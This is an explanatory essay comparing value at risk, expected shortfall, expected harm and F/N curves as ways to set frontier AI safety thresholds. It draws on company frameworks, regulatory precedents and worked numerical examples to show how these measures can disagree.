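# Choosing a tail risk measure for frontier AI safety thresholds, and whether its estimates can be backtested

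## What AI safety thresholds limit today, and what a risk measure adds

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish rules on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Each rule uses a threshold, set by the company in advance, beyond which the company must add safeguards or stop. Most thresholds describe what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. A threshold can also describe the risk itself, meaning how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

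Setting a limit on risk also requires choosing a risk measure, a rule that turns the range of possible harms into one number that can be compared with the limit. Releasing a model could lead to many outcomes, most of them mild and a few disastrous, and a tail risk measure depends only on the worst of them. Banks and their supervisors have argued for about thirty years over two such measures, value at risk and expected shortfall, and over how to check these forecasts against later losses. It is far from settled how much of that experience helps with AI catastrophes, which are rare, irreversible and partly caused by adversaries.

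### The loss and the limit

The basic quantity is the loss, written L: the harm from a stated activity over a stated period, in a stated unit. One example is the number of deaths over the next twelve months that result from offering a particular model to the public. Nobody knows L beforehand, so it is a random quantity, with a probability for each value it might take. A risk measure, written ρ, assigns one number to that whole distribution. A risk threshold then has the form

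ρ(L) ≤ B

or in words: the risk measure of L is at most B, where B is the limit.

Differences in period and unit make it hard to compare harm estimates with thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common thresholds in terms of expected harm, uses a cybercrime baseline of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This baseline was meant to be compared with California's legal definition of a catastrophe, but it is an annual total that includes what firms spend on defence, while the Californian definition counts property damage from a single incident. The paper therefore uses the $500 billion only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

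The scope of L matters even more. L can include all harm of some kind, such as every death from biological attack, or only the harm that AI adds. Measuring added harm requires a baseline, and the companies have chosen different ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives novices with biological and chemical weapons to the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example baseline for novel weapons, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model can therefore add more harm under one company's baseline than under another's.

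A baseline can also move as other companies release models. When Google judges whether its safeguards suffice, it considers what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is as capable and has few protections, Google counts the risk from its own release as probably low. If every company reasoned this way, each could find its own contribution small while the total risk grew. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires the risk report to be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

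Added harm is also harder to define with a tail measure than with an average. Average added harm is the average harm with AI minus the average harm without it. But a tail measure applied to added harm generally does not equal the tail measure with AI minus the tail measure without it. Whoever writes a tail threshold for added harm therefore has to state which of these two quantities it limits.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

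*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. For example, the European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk. Developers can measure and forecast training compute early, which makes it useful as a first filter, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger.

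A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. Capabilities track risk better than compute does, and they are easier to evaluate than risk itself. But a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines harm, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well its safeguards work.

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have had them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues give a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must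 not rise by more than Y percentage points.

A company can use such a limit in two ways. It can compare a risk estimate with the limit and add safeguards until the estimate falls below it, which is the usual practice elsewhere. Or it can use the limit to set a capability threshold. To do this, it builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to harm, and uses it to identify the capability at which risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring risk back down. Staff then test for that capability day to day. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use risk thresholds to determine adequate safety measures.

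Koessler and colleagues prefer the backwards route for now, and on either route they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. In their view, stating a risk limit gives a company a principled reason for placing a capability threshold where it does, makes it harder to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable, and helps the company direct its safety effort consistently. However, they call the risk estimates highly unreliable. AI is also a general-purpose technology with good and bad uses, and any limit involves contested judgements about how much benefit justifies how much harm.

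Koessler and colleagues also worry that a binding limit creates an incentive to produce low risk estimates. If the plausible range for a risk runs from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit, whoever picks the estimate within that range effectively decides whether the model passes, and that person may work for the company that wants to release it. However, they think risk thresholds should carry more weight as estimates become more reliable, so their advice depends heavily on whether anyone can show that the estimates have improved.

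### What the current texts limit

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and they mostly chose capabilities.

OpenAI comes closest to setting its own severity figure. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its thresholds, however, describe capabilities, at two levels called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient. In *Path to Astra*,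 published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical cybersecurity level for the first time. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was under way, but the September announcement still applied the existing one.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May for its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). It sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm therefore differ at least twentyfold in people and a hundredfold in dollars. OpenAI also says in the framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear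 weapons. But the risk tiers it publishes again describe capabilities, without probabilities.

Google uses the language of risk measures most directly. Version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 2026, was the latest listed at Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* in July. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it provides enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google doesn't quantify "severe", and the phrase could mean either the average harm, counting only severe outcomes, or an average that is itself severe. Suppose a model adds a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, which is 100 deaths on average. The model clearly meets the description on the first reading, but on the second it does so only if 100 deaths count as severe. Google accepts a deployment once it judges the increase in the likelihood of harm to be acceptable, and concedes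 that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the newest of the company policies, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. It describes likelihood only in words, saying that developers should argue strongly that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The numbers in the policy concern the pace of research. Anthropic treats AI research as automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to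 five times the cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now recommends the stricter standards for the whole industry but cannot promise to follow them alone. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) said these reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the policy doesn't specify which risk measure they should use.

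Public rules also leave the probability of harm unspecified. Measure 4.1 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. They may add risk estimates, and must justify why the resulting risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code lets them choose both the severity and the probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do set a severity. As Anterola and colleagues restate it, a risk is catastrophic if it would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

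| Text | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in one incident | No figure |
| Google, version 3.1 | "Severe", without a figure | No figure |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | COVID-19 or worse, for novel weapons only | No figure |
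| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No figure |
| US aviation | Loss of safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |

Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. Companies still do not appear to have clear limits on likelihood. A severity threshold alone rules nothing out, because almost any widely used technology has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths. The two state laws use that figure to mark which risks a developer must assess and manage, but a ceiling on those risks would also need a maximum probability.

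### Turning the spread into one number

The simplest way to supply that number is to cap an exceedance probability, the probability that the loss exceeds a stated size. A legislature could require that the chance of more than 50 deaths in a year stay below some p. Expected harm is the mean loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Value at risk (VaR) gives the loss that corresponds to a chosen probability. At tail level α, it is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α, so at 99% it is the smallest amount that the loss L has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so at 99% it is the average over the worst 1%.

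An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose that, over one year, releasing a model has a 99.5% chance of causing no deaths, a 0.4% chance of causing 100 deaths and a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000.

- The probability of more than 50 deaths is 0.5%.
- Expected harm is 0.004 × 100 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.4 deaths.
- VaR at 99% is zero, because the chance of any deaths at all is already below 1%.
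- ES at 99% is 10.4 ÷ 0.01 = 1,040 deaths. All the harm lies within the worst 1% of outcomes, and the other half of that 1% contributes nothing.

With a limit of 50 deaths, the same release passes on expected harm and on VaR but fails on ES, which is twenty times the limit. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" without naming a measure can choose one after seeing the estimates.

Risk estimates also need to be checked. A backtest does this by statistically comparing past risk forecasts with the losses that followed. If a bank forecasts its VaR at 99% every trading day, losses should exceed the forecast on about one day in a hundred, and many more such days are evidence against the bank's model. AI developers rely instead on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Google requires one when a model reaches a critical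 capability level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A risk measure can give a safety case a more specific main claim, since a reviewer can challenge "the ES of annual deaths is at most B" more easily than "the risk is acceptable".

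### Why banks needed such measures

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. It absorbs losses first, so depositors and other creditors, who provide most of the bank's funding, lose money only once the capital is gone. Supervisors therefore require each bank to hold enough capital to survive a very bad period, and they need an estimate of the losses to prepare for. Too low an estimate lets banks fail, while too high an estimate makes lending and trading expensive. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank rules, began to let banks calculate the capital for trading losses from their own VaR models, at a level of 99%. VaR at that level marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins. It doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are, so a bank could take on rare, enormous risks without raising its VaR.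 In its market risk standard of January 2019, the Committee replaced VaR with ES at 97.5% for setting that capital, though supervisors still test banks' models mainly by counting the days on which losses exceed VaR.

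## Expected harm, probability limits and tail averages compared

Regulators of chemical plants, tunnels and reactors use kinds of limits other than VaR and ES, and AI thresholds could use them too. All the candidates, including VaR and ES, are calculated from the same probability distribution of the loss L.

- Expected harm is the mean loss, E[L].
- The exceedance probability at size x is P(L > x).
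- VaR at tail level α, written VaR_α(L), is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α.
- An F/N curve plots F(n), the expected number of events per year that kill n or more people, against n.
- ES at tail level α is the average of VaR over all levels from α up to 1, or ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with the integral running from u = α to u = 1.
- The worst case is the smallest x for which P(L > x) = 0.

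The worst case is of little use as a threshold because, unlike the other measures, it takes no account of probability. Any model that knows some biology has at least a tiny chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills billions, and so does a university library. A limit on the worst case would have to forbid both or allow both, regardless of safeguards.

### A limit on the chance of catastrophe is a VaR limit

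A law that requires the chance of more than 50 deaths in a year to stay at or below 1% is the same kind of rule as a bank's VaR limit. It requires the 99% VaR of annual deaths to be at most 50. In general, P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α holds exactly when VaR_α(L) ≤ x.

The proof needs only the definition. If P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α, then x meets the condition in the definition of VaR. VaR is the smallest value that meets it, so VaR_α(L) ≤ x. For the other direction, suppose VaR_α(L) ≤ x. VaR itself meets the condition, so the chance of a loss above VaR is at most 1 − α. Every loss above x is also a loss above VaR, so the chance of a loss above x is at most 1 − α as well. (A smallest value always exists, because P(L > x) tends to its value at any point as x approaches that point from above.)

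The law in the example therefore requires VaR at 99% to be at most 50 deaths. It also has VaR's main weakness, which is that a disaster's size makes no difference once it passes 50 deaths. Most AI severity thresholds would become VaR limits with the same weakness if someone added the missing probability. For example, xAI defines a catastrophic misuse event as one with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). Capping the yearly chance of over 100 deaths at p would turn the deaths part of that definition into a VaR limit at level 1 − p.

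Under the template from Koessler and colleagues, the chance of X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This is also a VaR limit, but its tail level depends on the baseline chance. If the baseline chance is 3% and Y is 1, the total chance may reach 4%, so VaR at 96% must be at most X.

### F/N curves set many limits at once

One remedy is to set a probability limit for every size of disaster. Regulators do this by drawing a limit line on the F/N diagram and requiring an activity's F/N curve to stay below it. For rare events, the frequency F(n) is almost the same as the probability of at least one event with n or more deaths in a year, so every point on the line is another VaR limit. For example, VaR at 99.9% must stay below the number of deaths at which the line crosses a frequency of once in 1,000 years. The loss here is the death toll of the year's worst single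 event, whereas the other examples in this section count all deaths in a year.

*Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, describes such a line by its base point, slope and cut-offs. The base point, C, is the frequency allowed for one or more deaths. With slope k, the frequency allowed for n or more deaths is C/n^k. The cut-offs end the line at a maximum number of deaths or a minimum probability.

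The slope determines how much rarer larger disasters must be. With a slope of 1, a disaster ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so the product of frequency and deaths is the same all along the line. With a steeper slope, it must be more than ten times as rare. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* says a steep slope "builds in multiple fatality aversion". The Dutch nuclear rule, which Koessler and colleagues cite, has a slope of 2. It allows ten deaths at a probability of one in 100,000 per year, 100 deaths at one in 10 million, and 1,000 deaths at one in a billion.

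The slope also determines whether the line limits expected harm. The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of F(n) over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because an event that kills 100 people adds to F(n) at every n from 1 to 100. A slope of 2 limits this sum to about 1.64 × C, but with a slope of 1 the sum the line allows grows without bound as n increases, so the rule needs a cut-off on the number of deaths.

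Regulators often set two limits, and companies must reduce any risk between them as far as is reasonably practicable. Some regulators instead limit how often accidents may occur at a single level of harm. For major chemical sites, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has used a limit of one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people. About 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded it.

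There is no standard threshold to borrow for AI. A 2020 survey by Sandia National Laboratories, which Koessler and colleagues summarise, found that the acceptable yearly probability of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A British criterion for transporting dangerous substances was the most lenient, and a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels was the strictest. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what each rule counts as one activity, but a factor of 100,000 still gives whoever picks the precedent a wide choice of thresholds.

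### Two deployments with the same chance of disaster

Two hypothetical AI deployments illustrate how the measures differ. Each has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a disaster and otherwise causes no deaths. The disaster would kill 100 people in one case and 100,000 in the other.

| Measure | Disaster kills 100 | Disaster kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P(more than 50 deaths) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| VaR at 99% | 0 | 0 |
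| Expected deaths | 0.5 | 500 |
| ES at 99% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100,000 |
| F/N curve | 0.5% up to 100 deaths, then zero | 0.5% up to 100,000 deaths, then zero |

Both deployments meet a limit of "at most a 1% chance of more than 50 deaths", and both have a 99% VaR of zero. Their expected harm differs by a factor of 1,000, and so does their ES. An F/N line would also distinguish the deployments if it had a second point, such as at most a 0.01% chance of more than 10,000 deaths.

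Raising the tail level of VaR to 99.9% correctly separates the two deployments, giving 100 deaths for one and 100,000 for the other. But VaR at that level would still miss a disaster with a 0.05% chance, however large. VaR can also violate subadditivity, the rule that the measured risk of two activities together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

The example also shows why the exact definition of ES matters. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines it as the mean loss given that the loss is at least VaR, and then gives the integral form as equivalent. The two forms agree for the continuous distributions the paper considers, in which no single value has a positive probability, but they differ for an all-or-nothing disaster. For the deployment that might kill 100 people, VaR is zero, so the loss is always at least VaR and the conditional mean is the ordinary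 mean, 0.5 deaths. Changing "at least" to "more than" gives 100 deaths. The integral gives 50, because the worst 1% of outcomes is half disasters and half years without any deaths. A threshold that used the "at least" definition instead of the integral could therefore be a hundred times too lenient.

### For rare harm, ES is expected harm in other units

In the table, ES is exactly 100 times expected harm in both columns. A second formula for ES explains why. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), which applies ES to the outputs of generative models, writes it as a minimum:

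ES_α(L) = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(0, L − η)] / (1 − α) }

Here η is a trial cut-off, and the expectation is the average amount by which the loss exceeds it. The minimum occurs when η equals VaR. Now suppose the chance of any harm at all is at most 1 − α. Then VaR is zero, and putting η = 0 into the formula leaves

ES_α(L) = E[L] / (1 − α)

All the harm falls in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so the average over that share equals the expected harm divided by 1 − α.

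For rare harm, a limit of B on ES at 99% is therefore the same rule as a limit of B/100 on expected harm. The two measures rank such deployments in the same order and differ only in scale. Neither gives large disasters extra weight beyond their expected deaths. A one in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a one in a million chance of killing a million both have expected deaths of 1 and a 99% ES of 100.

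The formula also shows that a limit on expected harm limits ES. Because ES is the minimum over η, it can't exceed the value at η = 0, which is E[L]/(1 − α) for any loss that cannot be negative. A company that keeps expected deaths at or below 10 a year therefore has a 99% ES of at most 1,000, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, a 99% ES of at most 1,000 doesn't guarantee that expected deaths are at or below 10.

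Whether harm counts as rare depends on how the threshold defines L. If L is all the harm that criminals do with a model, including petty fraud, it will be above zero every year and the identity fails. If L counts only deaths in incidents that kill more than 50 people, the identity holds at the 99% level as long as the chance of such an incident in a given year is at most 1%.

Some theoretical models of AI catastrophe have this all-or-nothing form. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies a system that causes no loss until some parameter, such as the computing power used for training, crosses a critical point. The identity therefore applies if the chance of a crossing is at most 1 − α. Perrier also argues that limiting the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of a crossing. Limiting the chance of a crossing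 does limit the chance of a very large loss, because no loss occurs without a crossing. The converse assumes that very large losses begin just past the critical point. But in the power law Perrier later derives, larger losses require the parameter to go further past that point, so a crossing could be much more likely than a very large loss.

### Where ES stops responding to probability

ES has a blind spot of its own, at the other end of the scale. Let a disaster of fixed size D have probability p. Then

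ES_α(L) = D × min(p, 1 − α) / (1 − α)

Once p reaches 1 − α, the fraction equals 1 and ES equals D, however much more likely the disaster becomes. For a disaster that kills 100,000 people, the 99% ES is 100,000 whether the chance is 2% or 20%, although expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 20,000. A company that cut the chance from 20% to 2% would therefore not reduce its ES.

A deployment that risks a huge disaster fails any sensible limit in both cases, but one that risks a smaller disaster can pass. Under a limit of 1,000 deaths on ES at 99%, a deployment that rarely causes harm can have at most 10 expected deaths a year. Yet a deployment that was certain to kill 500 people every year would have an ES of 500 and pass easily, even though its expected deaths are fifty times higher than that maximum.

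Lowering the tail level reduces the problem. At 80%, ES is 10,000 for the 2% chance and 100,000 for the 20% chance. But the identity then applies to every harm with a chance of up to 20%, so the rule comes close to a limit on expected harm. At a tail level of zero, ES equals expected harm, and as the level approaches 100%, ES approaches the worst case.

### When ordinary costs hide the tail

Researchers use ES even though it often agrees with expected harm. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, gives the usual reason, which is that objectives based on expected value "can overlook tail risks". This is a good argument where an activity does some harm every day and causes a disaster only occasionally, because a reduction in the daily harm can then outweigh a worse tail in the average.

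Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, shows this with a simulated delivery business. The business forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them, and AI can take over any of these stages. The loss is the total cost or time. In one version of the simulation, replacing all three stages with AI had these effects:

| Measure | No AI | AI at every stage |
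|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.97 | 11.83 |
| P(loss above 30) | 17% | 5% |
| VaR at 95% | 42.84 | 30.58 |
| ES at 95% | 50.45 | 63.09 |

AI looks better on every measure except ES, because Perrier gave the AI stages a small chance of extreme failure, about 2% for forecasting. A few such failures can fall within the worst 5% of runs, where they raise the average but barely change the cutoff for the worst 5%.

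However, Perrier assumed these failures for the example and had no data on real AI systems. The result also depends on how the stages interact. In a second version, which tracks the business as it moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, all four measures got worse with AI at every stage. The simulation is good evidence that the measures can disagree, but it doesn't show how often AI makes them disagree in practice.

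The argument for ES is weaker for catastrophe thresholds, because a threshold can leave ordinary costs out of L. If it does, and the harm is rare, ordinary costs can't mask catastrophic losses in the expected harm.

### Expected harm in a model of cybercrime

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into an AI threshold is the expected-harm model of Anterola and colleagues. They credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm for misuse thresholds, but the earlier paper is more guarded. Koessler and colleagues say that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a regulator hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. But they present an expected value as only one form a threshold can take, and they note that, at least for deaths, regulators more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity.

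Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten pathways, from phishing to attacks on a whole country's systems. For each pathway they compute

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. For example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year to take over a large company's network and hold it to ransom, at $4 million per success. They then suppose that AI adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed. That makes 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion more harm a year.

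Across all ten pathways, a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's April 2026 Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in harm. About 73% of this comes from small, frequent crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The paper compares the total with a rough reference of $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law.

A probability limit can give the opposite result on the same numbers. Only two of the pathways, disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and strategic attacks on a whole country ($10 billion), have an average harm above $1 billion per success. Multiplying out the paper's entries for these two gives about 0.0026 extra successes a year, or roughly one every 380 years. If every success did exactly the average damage, the model would easily pass a 1% annual limit on the chance of adding an incident above $1 billion, even though its expected harm is 68 times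 the reference figure.

That pass could easily become a fail, though. The paper's entries also imply 0.35 extra successful attacks a year through software suppliers, at an average of $500 million each. If one in ten of these did more than $1 billion in damage, the yearly chance of such a loss would be nearly 4% and the model would fail. The paper doesn't give the spread around its averages, so nobody can compute a VaR or an ES from it. Expected harm needs only the average harm per success, which is a practical advantage when data are this limited.

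Even the averages are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten pathways so that the baseline would add up to their estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime, so the large share of small crimes is partly their own assumption. The 60% success rate comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Multiplying their estimates for the separate steps of such an attack gives 8.4%, a sevenfold gap that they do not resolve. They also leave out any benefit from AI in defence. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the small crimes, the total would drop to $30.7 billion.

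Their firmest conclusion is that public release adds more than $1 billion a year, which holds across their whole range for the baseline. They estimate only $0.32 billion for access restricted to vetted users, but this figure depends on their own guesses about how many attackers vetting would stop.

For biological attacks they don't assign values to N or h, because there is almost no record of sophisticated attacks. They sketch a rule for future use, which would apply when the 90th percentile of experts' simulated estimates shows AI raising the probability of a successful attack by more than some factor, such as two. By the equivalence proved above, this is a VaR rule. With a factor of two, it applies when there is more than a 10% chance that AI more than doubles the probability of success. So even the strongest advocates of expected harm use a quantile when they cannot estimate the harm.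 However, the 10% chance describes the experts' uncertainty about how much AI raises the probability of success, and doesn't measure how many people would die.

### Should large disasters count for more than their expected deaths?

Expected harm treats one event that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 events that each kill one. Many safety regulators treat them differently, setting separate limits on individual risk (the yearly chance that a given person dies) and societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many people). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an early theorist of acceptable risk. A steep F/N line penalizes large events further.

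The best reason for a penalty is that a large disaster does more damage than its death toll shows. It can overwhelm hospitals, bring down governments and destroy the institutions that would organise a recovery. Ten accidents over ten years also let people learn from each one before the next, which a single accident ten times as large does not. In the extreme case, if everyone died, there would be no future generations either. Koessler and colleagues consider it prudent to keep a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms because risk estimates are uncertain. An estimate may be too low, and that error is most harmful when no one can undo the damage.

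The first objection to the penalty is that it can leave the people at risk less safe. The Dutch line allows an activity with a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing ten people. It forbids one with a one in 100 million chance per year of killing 1,000, because the limit at that size is one in a billion. The forbidden activity has a tenth of the expected deaths. If both activities expose the same population evenly, every person is safer with the forbidden one, so it is hard to explain to them whom the rule protects.

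It is also unclear how large a penalty the public wants. Regulators often appeal to "societal concerns" about disasters, but HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a research report on dreaded risks, calls this an "arguably somewhat elusive and nebulous concept". A penalty can draw attention away from more ordinary harm. Jackson and colleagues make this objection to the companies' cyber thresholds, which they think focus too much on novel, unlikely attacks. They think gradual improvements in common techniques could shift the balance between attackers and defenders while people watch for more dramatic attacks.

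Much of the disagreement disappears if L includes the further damage. If a disaster that kills 100,000 people would also cause a famine, the famine deaths belong in L, and expected harm then includes them. This leaves only a preference against deaths occurring together, regardless of any further damage, and the example of the two activities is a strong argument against that preference.

A regulator who still wants the penalty has to weight the loss before averaging, because for rare harm ES is only expected harm divided by a constant. For a single possible disaster with probability p and D deaths, the Dutch line requires p to be at most 0.001/D², which caps p × D², the expected square of the deaths, at 0.001. Writing the rule this way makes the penalty explicit, so people can argue about the exponent. But squaring the deaths also makes the result depend heavily on probabilities that nobody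 knows well. A one in a million chance of killing a million people counts ten times as much as a one in ten chance of killing 1,000, although its expected deaths are a hundred times lower.

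## Coherence, and whether separate risks may be added

Safety thresholds for AI usually apply to one model, one company or one kind of harm at a time, but the public faces all of these risks together. Whether limits on the parts also limit the whole depends on the risk measure. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms for risk measures, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them. For any two losses X and Y, the axioms are:

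- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss m raises the measured risk by exactly m, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the measured risk by λ, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the measured risk of the total is at most the sum of the measured risks, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

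Expected harm, ES and the worst case satisfy all four. VaR satisfies only the first three.

### Do the axioms make sense for deaths?

Monotonicity requires that a deployment not be rated safer than another if it kills at least as many people in every possible future. This is hard to object to, but some familiar statistics violate it. The standard deviation of a certain loss is zero, so ranking systems by standard deviation would make one that was certain to kill 1,000 people look safer than one that might kill ten.

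Under translation invariance, a bank that sets aside m dollars lowers its measured risk by m, because every possible net loss falls by m. The measured risk is therefore the amount of money the bank needs to hold. Ten certain deaths should likewise add ten to the measured risk, but no reserve can offset deaths. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that bank capital has no counterpart for irreversible harm from AI agents, which are models that take actions such as making payments. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity.

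In place of capital, Nagaraj and Lee use safeguards, such as human review, ways to reverse an action, and hard restrictions on what the agent can do. Their risk measure isn't a single number. It is the set of all combinations of safeguards that keep harm within its limits. They then check which axioms this measure satisfies:

| Axiom | Nagaraj and Lee's verdict |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Holds |
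| Translation invariance | Fails, because a safeguard does not remove a fixed amount of harm |
| Positive homogeneity | Dropped, because harm can grow faster than the deployment |
| Subadditivity | Holds formally, but is worth little when agents share one model |

These verdicts apply to the set of safeguards. ES itself, which Nagaraj and Lee use to define the limits, still satisfies all four axioms. Translation invariance clearly fails in their simulation of an AI agent. An extra unit of review lowered VaR by $4,056 when there was almost no review, but by only $589 when there was already plenty.

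Their reason for dropping positive homogeneity is less convincing. They point out that reviewers become overloaded as a deployment grows, so twice as many users could cause more than twice the harm. But the axiom is about doubling the losses, not the users. If doubling the users triples every loss, a homogeneous measure correctly triples too. Giving large disasters extra weight, however, does require dropping the axiom. Under the Dutch nuclear rule's penalty, for example, doubling every death toll quadruples the measured risk.

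Banks usually defend subadditivity by pointing to diversification, since a loss on one investment may coincide with a gain on another. Deaths caused by one AI system are never offset by another system, so this argument doesn't carry over directly. When the losses are deaths, the better argument is administrative. A regulator using a subadditive measure can assess activities separately, add the results and know that the total risk is no higher than the sum.

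### Splitting a risk until every part passes

The VaR of two systems together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI systems each have a 0.6% chance per year of killing 1,000 people, and that they fail independently. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, because its chance of causing any deaths is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.994² = 1.196%, which is above 1%, so together they have a 99% VaR of 1,000 deaths.

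ES satisfies the axiom here. Each system has an ES of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 deaths. For the two together, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of a 0.0036% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 0.9964% chance of 1,000 deaths. The combined ES is therefore about 1,004 deaths, which is less than the sum of the separate values, 1,200.

| Measure | One system | Two that fail independently | Two that always fail together |
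|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any deaths | 0.6% | 1.196% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| VaR at 99% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| ES at 99% | 600 | 1,004 | 1,200 |

In the last column, a shared flaw makes both systems fail at the same moment. The disaster is twice as large, yet VaR drops back to zero. A company could therefore meet a VaR limit by making its systems fail together.

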